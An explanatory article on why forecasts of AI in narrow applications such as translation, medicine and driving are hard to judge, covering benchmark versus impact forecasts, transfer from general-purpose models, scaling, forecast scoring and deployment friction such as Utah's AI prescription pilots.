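# Transfer across domains and the difficulty of forecasting AI in narrow applications

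## What a forecast about one application predicts

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) in narrow applications predict when a machine will do one kind of work and what will then happen to the people who do it now. The best-known examples are about radiology, translation and driving. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Several companies missed the dates by which they had promised driverless cars. In 2018 a team of researchers announced that their system translated as well as professionals, and other researchers disputed the result the same year. Commentators often cite such cases as failures and as a reason to distrust predictions about more general AI.

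Whether the cases support that conclusion depends on what the forecasters had predicted, which is hard to establish because people use the same short sentence to make quite different predictions.

### One sentence and four predictions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. One question asked when a machine could translate about as well as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages. The abstract lists translation, with the date 2024, among the activities in which AI would outperform humans. A reader of the abstract would probably have pictured AI matching a professional translator by then, which is a higher standard than the question set.

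Even with the standard fixed, a person who says the sentence may mean any of four things.

| Level | Meaning of the sentence | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A system will match a professional's score on a particular test | The results of that test |
| Feasibility | A well-resourced lab could build such a system within a year if it chose to | A demonstration, or an informed judgement of what labs could do |
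| Use | Customers will give machines the work they now give to professionals | Records of who translates what |
| Jobs and prices | Translators will lose work, or customers will pay less | Employment and price statistics |

A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed way of scoring. For translation, the main one is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people rate the output of many systems alongside a human translation of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined its detailed error ratings in *REBEAL*. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best system outscored it in all three pairs, so on this benchmark the forecast came true on schedule.

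The result depends on the test, though. For 2025 the organisers chose documents that were hard to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten language pairs. In five others the human translation alone ranked first, including Japanese into Chinese, where a machine had won the year before. The ten successes include English into Maasai, where the machine scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human 9.6. The organisers judged translation quality in that pair largely unusable, so matching the human there means little.

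The choice of judge matters as well. Automatic scoring in 2025 ranked a system named Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower, perhaps because its developers had used automatic scores as a training signal. Human judges also differ among themselves. By the method of the 2018 announcement, the forecast came true six years early. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) disputed the announcement, suggesting that raters may have missed the difference between human and machine translation because they saw single sentences without the surrounding document. A follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), found that non-experts saw parity where professional translators did not. Professionals also rated the machine more favorably when sentences arrived in random order,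 since they could no longer notice inconsistencies such as one product name translated in two ways.

The 2016 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has seen a machine do it. But the survey question also required breadth across most popular languages and most types of text, and a win in three language pairs does not establish that. In the 2025 competition, the human translation from English into Japanese scored 89.2 and the best system scored 85.8. That result shows what the entrants had built by then, but not what the richest lab could have built with a year's effort on Japanese alone.

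Actual use makes demands that a benchmark may not test. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) reports that its previous translation model scored above 90 out of 100 on a standard set of test sentences translated into and out of English and Chinese, with the team's automatic judge doing the scoring. On 5,000 samples of real-world text, however, 56.0% of the model's outputs contained at least one accuracy problem, and 21.2% left something out or added something. Such errors seldom make a text less fluent, but they determine whether a customer can use it without post-editing, which means paying a person to correct the machine's draft. The team reports that its new model cuts the share of samples with omissions or additions by 74%. Some customers can tolerate even fewer errors, since one misplaced formatting tag in a video game's translated text can break the program.

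A forecast about one application can be right about a system's benchmark performance but wrong about whether people use it. People may also start using a system before it does well on the benchmark. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page doesn't need professional quality, and may use a machine translator years before it meets any professional standard.

Effects on jobs and prices are a further step removed from the quality of the machine. Suppose that machines write the drafts and translators correct them, each handling twice as many words as before, and that the price per word halves. If customers respond by ordering twice as much translation, the number of translators stays the same. If they order no more than before, half the translators lose their jobs, even though the machine is just as good.

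Predictions about the two lower levels, benchmark and feasibility, are capability forecasts, while predictions about use, jobs, prices or output are impact forecasts. Experts tend to answer the two kinds of question differently even when the logic barely changes. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation, questions the researchers regarded as logically similar. The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations.

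### Specialised systems, general models and friction

Until recently, the usual way to automate a task was to train a specialised system for that task alone, such as a classifier that detects disease in chest X-rays. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, learns from broad data and can be used for many tasks. Developers first pretrain it on a large dataset, from which it learns general patterns, in the case of language mostly by predicting the next piece of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job.

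The general route has spread widely in translation, where most teams in the 2025 competition used large language models, usually by fine-tuning them. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, got their results at translation time. They prompted a model to produce a series of refined candidates for each passage, then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

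Transfer across domains, or spillover, occurs when progress in one field, or on general systems, improves performance in another field. A person who studies only the history of translation software would not anticipate it. In the Tencent team's comparison, two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, average about 92 out of 100 across four translation benchmarks, against 71 for Microsoft's dedicated translation service. Specialisation still helps in some cases. Tencent's own small translation model scores 88.5, ahead of every general model the team ran without extended reasoning.

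Deployment friction is anything that delays or limits the use of a system that can already do the task, such as the need for official approval, legal liability, cost, or the work of fitting the system into existing routines. If a court accepts only sworn translations, a machine that translates perfectly still faces friction because it cannot swear an oath. If a customer rejects a machine's translation because it dropped a paragraph, the problem is a shortfall in capability, not friction. This distinction is sometimes harder to draw, especially in driving.

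### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually state probabilities rather than a single date, and researchers summarise these with a median forecast, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Researchers can find a group's median forecast in two ways. One is to ask each person for their own 50% date and take the middle answer. The other, which Grace and colleagues used, is to fit a probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and read off the year at which the average reaches 50%. For the translation question, the middle answer was 7 years and the averaged curve gave 8, a difference large enough to change whether a forecast counts as correct. Part of the difference arose because the average also included a second wording of the question.

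Somebody must then resolve the forecast, which means judging by stated criteria whether the event happened. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda drawn from a panel of experts, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) ask for targets that anyone can evaluate objectively and unambiguously, but concede that such targets are very difficult to write. For example, Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged on the translation question that machines had not reached the bilingual amateur's level by February 2023, and described such judgements as somewhat subjective. He could count only what labs had shown in public, so his method would miss a feasible system that nobody had built or disclosed.

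The usual measure of a resolved forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. A forecaster who says 70% on ten occasions and sees seven of the events happen scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 100% each time, the three misses would have scored 1 each, for an average of 0.30.

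Under this rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

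The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little of a technology. A forecaster who gives 70% to an advance that fails to happen scores 0.49, and so does one who gives 30% to an advance that happens.

### Too early and too late

Good forecasters set some dates too early and others too late. As Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains, a 50% date is about equally likely to be either. By the magazine's count, the 2016 survey's forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, as ordinary uncertainty would produce. Errors that are mostly in one direction need another explanation, and the direction helps to identify it.

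Suppose a forecaster extends the past trend of translation software and predicts that a certain capability will arrive in 2030. If general-purpose models then bring a large improvement from outside the field, the capability will arrive earlier. A forecast of widespread use or job losses in the same field can still be too early, because regulators, insurers or customers may hold the system back even if it works on time.

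When a capability forecast proves too early, the task was most likely harder than early demonstrations suggested. Friction can't be the cause, because it only affects systems that can already do the task. In driving, much of the difficulty comes from situations that are individually rare but together determine whether a car is safe enough. An impact forecast can also prove too late if people adopt a tool while it is still mediocre because it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm.

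Levermore's comparison with the 2016 survey partly fits this pattern. He found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and computer code, which general-purpose language models do, and more slowly than they expected in robotics and game playing.

The direction of an error is a clue that can mislead. One of the 2016 milestones was to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game *Angry Birds*. Levermore counted it as unmet, but the leading labs may not have cared to try. In that case, the apparent error reflects the labs' priorities more than what they could have done. Readers can also see an error that the forecaster never made if they mistake a prediction about capability for one about impact. Someone who takes "AI will translate as well as a professional by 2024" to mean that translators would be out of work by then will judge the forecast far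 too early, although the 2024 competition results show that it was about right.

Researchers and commentators have offered three explanations for the forecasting record in radiology, translation and driving. The first is that a field's progress comes largely from general methods and models developed outside it, so its own history is a poor guide to its future. The second is that the technology arrived roughly on time, but approval, liability, workflow and demand delayed its effects. The third is that forecasts did reasonably well where researchers collected them systematically, and only the famous predictions failed.

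## The view that progress comes from outside the field

People who forecast AI in one application usually start from how fast its systems have improved and how far they still have to go. The argument against this approach is that much of the progress comes from outside the field. Any single field has few researchers, and their data and computing budgets are much smaller than those of the laboratories that build general-purpose models. When those laboratories find a better method, every field that can use it may improve quickly, and forecasters cannot predict when this will happen from a field's past record.

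On this view, a trend line shows how quickly a field's current methods improve, but not when new methods will replace them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one such replacement, in which models that only predicted the next piece of web text overtook the specialised models that had led on language tasks. The post also gives an example of ability that did not transfer, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

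### From broad data to one task

During pretraining, a model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training program compares those probabilities with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right piece would have been slightly more probable. The average error over many passages is called the loss. Developers repeat these adjustments over hundreds of billions of pieces of text or more, from very mixed sources. One public collection, the Pile, includes program code, medical papers, court opinions and film subtitles.

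Training text is not labelled by task, but the same regularities help a model predict many kinds of text. A model that handles percentages correctly makes better predictions in both a company's earnings report and a paper on a drug trial. Because training adjusts one set of parameters for all the sources, it favours abilities that are useful for many of them.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but that alone doesn't make it a useful service. Developers can adapt it to one task by fine-tuning, which continues its training on examples from the field. Prompting takes fewer resources and doesn't change the model's parameters. The user puts some solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern.

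Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, show how little of a good prompt has to come from the field. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on medical exam questions with no medical training beyond what it had picked up from general text. For each new question, their program gave GPT-4 the five most similar questions from a pool of solved ones. GPT-4 had written the reasoning for each solved question, and the program had discarded any whose reasoning led to the wrong answer. GPT-4 then answered the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program took the most common answer. The only medical input was the pool of questions with their correct answers. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's reasoning with examples written by clinicians, accuracy was about three points lower.

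### A model with a transfer coefficient

The argument becomes easier to test as an equation:

yearly gain in the field = own progress + (transfer coefficient × general progress)

Own progress is what the field's researchers add with their own data and methods. General progress is the yearly improvement in general-purpose systems. The transfer coefficient is the number of points the field gains for each unit of general progress. This coefficient would have been close to zero for AlphaGo's successors in any other line of work.

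Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field's best system scores 40 on a scale where customers want 80. The field's own progress adds 2 points a year, general progress runs at 1 unit a year, and the coefficient on general progress is 0.5. The score then rises by 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points a year. A forecaster who looks only at the scores extends this straight line and expects 80 after 16 years. The annual scores match the forecast for six years. Then general progress speeds up to 10 units a year. The score, now 55, rises by 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 points a year and reaches 80 about 9.6 years from the start, more than six years ahead of the forecast.

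More careful study of the six quiet years would not have helped, because fields with very different coefficients can produce exactly the same record.

| Transfer coefficient | Own progress per year | Gain per year, years 1 to 6 | Gain per year afterwards | Years until the score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
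| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 7.2 |

While general progress is steady, a field's scores show only the combined effect of general progress and progress specific to the field. Forecasters can estimate how strongly general progress affects the field only when its pace changes, and by then they already need the estimate.

The table also shows how overestimating the effect of outside progress distorts a forecast. A forecaster who notices the acceleration and believes that outside progress explains nearly all the field's past gains will use a coefficient of 2 and expect a score of 80 after 7.2 years. If the true coefficient is 0.1, the score will reach 80 after 13.4 years, about six years later than forecast.

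### What scaling predicts and what it doesn't

The equation assumes that a forecaster can follow general progress, and in one respect that progress is very regular. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected evidence that a language model's loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as developers increase its size, training data and training computation. This pattern, known as a scaling law, holds over several orders of magnitude and lets a laboratory estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

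Particular skills did not improve as smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of three-digit additions, while the version with 13 billion solved 8% and the one with 175 billion solved 80%. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since the temperature on one day varies much more than the average for a season. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a 2023 overview, says that a laboratory training a larger model is buying a "mystery box", because it can count on valuable new abilities without knowing which.

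The smooth fall in loss as models grow supports the idea that general progress improves many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues found this even in product recommendation, a field with its own specialised algorithms, where larger language models did better with very little training data for that purpose. But the jumps in particular abilities mean that the transfer coefficient need not be constant. Anyone who had measured it for addition on models below 6 billion parameters would have found almost no transfer and concluded that general progress was irrelevant to arithmetic.

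Part of the abruptness may come from the marking, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and then to 0.93, the share of correct sums rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%, which is close to GPT-3's results. A forecaster who tracked single digits would have had some warning, but only someone who already suspected that the task was within reach would have had reason to track them.

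### General against specialised models

If most progress in a field comes from outside it, general-purpose models should overtake the systems that specialists built for that field. In 2023, researchers could test this in medicine and finance.

GPT-4's rival in medicine was Med-PaLM 2, a general model that Google had fine-tuned on medical material. Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, compared the two models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. The best known, MedQA, has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, and it trailed on seven of the nine sets. With a fuller method that used selected examples and repeated voting, it scored 90.2% and matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine. To check that they had not simply tuned their prompts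 to the test, the researchers held back a fifth of the questions until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those and 90.6% on the rest.

Both prompts were used with the same model, so the reversal between them means that an estimate of how much general progress had transferred to medicine depended on how much work went into the prompt. The researchers also caution that some of the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data, and that multiple-choice exams leave out much of what doctors do.

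In finance, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) wrote in *BloombergGPT* that results from existing specialised models showed that "general models cannot replace them". They trained a model with 50 billion parameters on 363 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Bloomberg's financial archives and 345 billion from general sources. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, did better on four of the five shared tests. It scored 76.5% against 43.4% on questions that required several steps of arithmetic over financial reports. BloombergGPT did better, by 60.8 to 56.7, at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements.

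Small models fine-tuned for a single task held up better against general models than Bloomberg's large model did. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model, scored 95.4 at sorting commodity headlines, against GPT-4's 86.0. At identifying names in agreements, a much simpler statistical model scored 82.7 after training on similar documents, but only 17.2 after training on ordinary news. Specialisation helped when the training data closely resembled the test data, but was fragile otherwise.

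Li and colleagues come closer to measuring the transfer coefficient directly. They scored ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are one step of general progress apart, on the same financial tasks with no examples in the prompt.

| Financial task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | 68.5 | 69.1 | 0.6 |
| Names in financial agreements | 29.2 | 36.1 | 6.9 |
| Sentiment of news and short posts | 75.9 | 87.2 | 11.3 |
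| Sorting commodity headlines | 71.8 | 84.2 | 12.4 |
| Single questions on financial reports | 48.6 | 68.8 | 20.2 |
| Relations between named entities in filings | 21.0 | 42.3 | 21.3 |

The gains are only roughly comparable because the scoring rules differ between rows. Even so, the same step added almost nothing on one finance task and more than 20 points on another, so a single coefficient for finance would describe neither.

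In most comparisons from 2026, general models outperformed specialised ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, reports an average of 37.3% for 24 general-purpose models and 25.0% for four specialised for science. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, raters who did not know which system had produced an answer preferred OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Thinking to two specialised medical systems. *PsychiatryBench* reports a smaller gap, with Google's specialised MedGemma scoring 78.5%, only slightly below the 80.2% of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma did best at classifying specific disorders and fell further behind on open-ended work such as management plans.

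Two studies of how well AI answers doctors' everyday questions reached opposite results. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports on a study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which general models beat OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that many American doctors use. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions. On accuracy, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won was 24.7 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses.

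Neither result is conclusive. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, emailing 12,000 physicians to get those 149, and the questions came from its own users. The real questions in the NYU study came from a hospital's ChatGPT service. So each kind of tool won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of tool. Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, a public test, and OpenEvidence still led, but by less.

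Most of these comparisons have another weakness as evidence about transfer. As *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out, the specialised and general models differ in size and generation as well as in specialisation. A cleaner design tests one model before and after training in the field. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FrontierMat*, using 330 problems from current materials research. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, scored 36.7% as released and 55.4% after training on materials science. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model they tested, scored 53.7%, which is within the margin of error of the trained model's score.

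Starting from the small model, field training added 18.7 points, and switching to a much stronger general model added 17.0. The same team built the benchmark and the adapted model, and used the benchmark to guide the adaptation, so the 18.7 may be too high. Still, the result fits the equation better than it fits the claim that only outside progress matters, because the field's own term was as large as the transferred one. The specialists achieved their gain by building on a general model.

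### One ability or many

A coefficient that varies from task to task would matter less if one underlying ability drove most scores. Epoch AI looked for such an ability in 39 benchmarks, covering subjects from graduate science to software repair. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

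The second sum was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models with high values tended to be good at long computer tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and those with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

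Epoch AI notes that these figures can be too high. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so unrelated abilities will correlate as long as both improve over time. Researchers also disagree about how models' abilities are structured. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one analysis of language models found three distinct abilities and another found a single general one.

For forecasting, it matters more why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. In the deep world, a transfer coefficient should hold even for a task nobody has thought about yet. In the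 contingent world, it largely reflects where developers spent money, so a forecaster would have to predict where they will spend next. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Forecasters can use the common factor whichever world is real. Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into an index of general capability and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which gives the expected score of a model at any level of the index. The slope of the curve is a transfer coefficient, and it varies with the score. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shape, the slope is proportional to S(1 − S), where S is the share of questions the model gets right. This product is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.25 at 50%, about 13 times as much. Scores in a field can therefore stay low for years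 and then rise quickly even if general capability improves at a steady pace, whereas the jump in the worked example needed a burst of outside progress.

### Links between fields in patents

Economists tried to measure links between fields long before language models, using patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used data on 1.8 million American patents to map which technology classes draw on which others, based on citations from 1975 to 1994. Patenting in a class tended to be higher after 1995 when the classes it usually cites had produced many inventions. Because the map used only the earlier citations, it is a transfer coefficient estimated in advance, and it had real predictive power. However, it predicts the number of patents, which is weak evidence of how well the technology works.

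Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of US patents into technology domains and estimated how much each domain's performance improves per year from how central its patents are in the patent network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a kind of network management software. The fastest domains are mostly software. Because the method relies on the patent network, it can estimate a rate for a technology whose performance nobody has tracked. But the rate is an average, so it can't be used to predict when a method from outside the domain is about to arrive.

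### Two forecasts of where general progress would reach

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford made the best-known attempt to predict which work machines would take over. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. The model relied on three supposed obstacles for machines: fine perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. In the terms used here, they estimated a transfer coefficient for each occupation and expected it to be lowest where work is creative or social.

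Measures built around later AI rank occupations very differently from Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that Frey and Osborne's risk scores correlate with wages at −0.56, so they generally rated low-paid work as most at risk. The measures that focus on AI correlate with wages at between 0.27 and 0.54. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds a rank correlation of −0.58 between an index of exposure to generative AI and the 2013 ranking. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), whose ratings helped set the newer pattern, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, with higher-paid jobs potentially more exposed.

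Later exposure measures do not by themselves refute the 2013 ranking, because they measure something different. Frey and Osborne asked whether any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, could take over a job. Exposure measures estimate how much of a job language models could affect, whether by replacing the worker or by helping. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) builds an index that also covers robots and software, and it correlates modestly with both Frey and Osborne's estimates (0.29) and the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (0.39). Frey and Osborne did not foresee that general progress would reach writing, analysis and programming before warehouses and kitchens. They had assumed that the obstacles of their own time would also hold back later methods.

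One narrower forecast of transfer came true. In 2020 the State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later, predicted that attention-based networks would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. Attention lets a network weigh every part of its input against every other part. It is the core of the transformer, a design first built for machine translation. Vision had its own specialised design, the convolutional network, and had been improving steadily. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the past grades, counts the prediction as correct because transformers led the main image-classification benchmark by 2021.

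State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* stresses that the prediction came before Google published its Vision Transformer. But the paper appeared the same month, and researchers had already been trying attention on images. This makes the prediction less impressive, but it also suggests how such forecasts become possible. The predictors named a specific method, the field it would move into and a test, at a time when early experiments had shown that the method could handle the new kind of data. In 2018, the same publication had predicted that a drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results within a year, and it graded that prediction a miss.

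### Estimating the coefficient beforehand

Unless forecasters set the coefficient before they know the outcome, this view can be used to explain any result and so cannot be used to predict one. If a field moves faster than its trend, they can say that outside progress reached it. If progress comes later than they forecast from outside progress, they can say that they set the coefficient too high.

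People have predicted broad rankings of occupations' exposure to AI moderately well. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the economist Edward Felten and colleagues scored occupations using a survey of 2,000 online workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the respondents judged whether applications such as image recognition could serve each of 52 human abilities. The resulting scores have a rank correlation of 0.80 with the generative-AI index that disagreed so sharply with Frey and Osborne. That correlation compares two sets of ratings, and predicting actual use is a harder test. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with the observed use of Claude across 756 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.64. These ratings are much better than guessing, but they account for only about two fifths of the variation in use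 (0.64 squared is 0.41). They also came from raters who had already seen what language models could do.

Single tasks are harder to forecast, as the gains of 0.6 and 21.3 points within finance show. Once several general models have taken a test of a task, a forecaster can fit a curve of the kind Epoch AI uses and estimate how much the next step of general progress should raise the score. This works less well near the bottom of the curve, where scores hardly move and a few lucky answers can change the estimate. Before any general model has attempted the task, forecasters have only ratings and early experiments to use.

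If the view is right and gains come from outside a field, several fields should improve at about the same time and from the same source. This prediction doesn't require a coefficient for any single field. Nori and colleagues found something like this pattern when they applied their prompting method unchanged to exams in law, accounting, philosophy, nursing and other subjects. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points over asking the question alone, compared with 7.1 points in medicine. If one field improved sharply while others with similar tasks did not, that would count against the view and suggest that the gains came from the field's own researchers or data.

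Even a good estimate of the coefficient leaves a wide range of dates. In the worked example, a forecaster who knew that general progress was about to speed up tenfold, and who had narrowed the coefficient to between 0.1 and 0.5, could still say only that the score would reach 80 after somewhere between 9.6 and 13.4 years.

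## The view that deployment is what forecasters misjudge

The second explanation of the forecasting record is that forecasters were roughly right about when systems would reach the scores customers want, but misjudged how long it would then take for people's jobs to change. Even a forecaster who knew the exact year a system would reach such a score would know only when a machine could do the work.

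The record partly supports this view. The 2016 survey's capability forecasts were not, on the whole, too early, and its date for translation was about right. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, which covered perhaps a decade or two, looks much worse as a guide to employment. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses in particular groups, such as first-time job seekers, but these figures are far from what many readers took the 47% to mean.

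The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They separate four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go: inventing new methods, such as language models; making products; a person or firm deciding to use a product; and the wider social process by which use spreads. They had earlier listed about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, for purposes such as setting insurance premiums or judging the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers.

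Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the economic effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. The view depends heavily on this claim, because if better AI shortens the later stages, the pace of AI progress is important to forecasts.

Those stages are proving safety, gaining approval, settling liability and insurance, arranging payment, fitting the technology into daily work, investing in whatever else it needs, and seeing how demand responds. They overlap, and many products skip some.

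### Proof of safety

Proving that a system is safe takes as long as observing enough cases, and a pilot in Utah makes the number of cases explicit. In October 2026 the state let an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026), which draws on the company's announcement, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, and the final check is a monthly 10% sample. To advance, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written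 approval.

If the true rate of serious harm is r, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Seeing no serious harm in 100 patients therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%, and seeing none in 500 rules out only rates above about 0.6%. Even a system that never caused serious harm would need this many patients to establish these limits. Driverless cars seldom crash seriously in any given mile, so testing their safety this way takes a very large number of miles.

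Better AI does help a company pass on the first attempt. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires its system to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 99% would average ten disagreements in 1,000, one more than allowed, and would pass that second stage slightly less than half the time. A system at 99.5% would pass it about 97% of the time.

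Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives early results from the state's first prescribing pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other cases they asked for more information, but a second physician who reviewed the same file usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The sample was small, but the results suggest that an AI cannot agree with physicians much more often than they agree with each other.

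The Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, and evidence of benefit takes even longer to gather. In a status report at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most of those measurements for later phases.

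### Approval, liability and payment

How long approval takes depends on agency procedures and politics, and officials can shorten it sharply by waiving a rule. As the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) explains, state and federal law did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements under a 2024 law that lets the state suspend particular rules for a trial, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Neither decision required an advance in AI.

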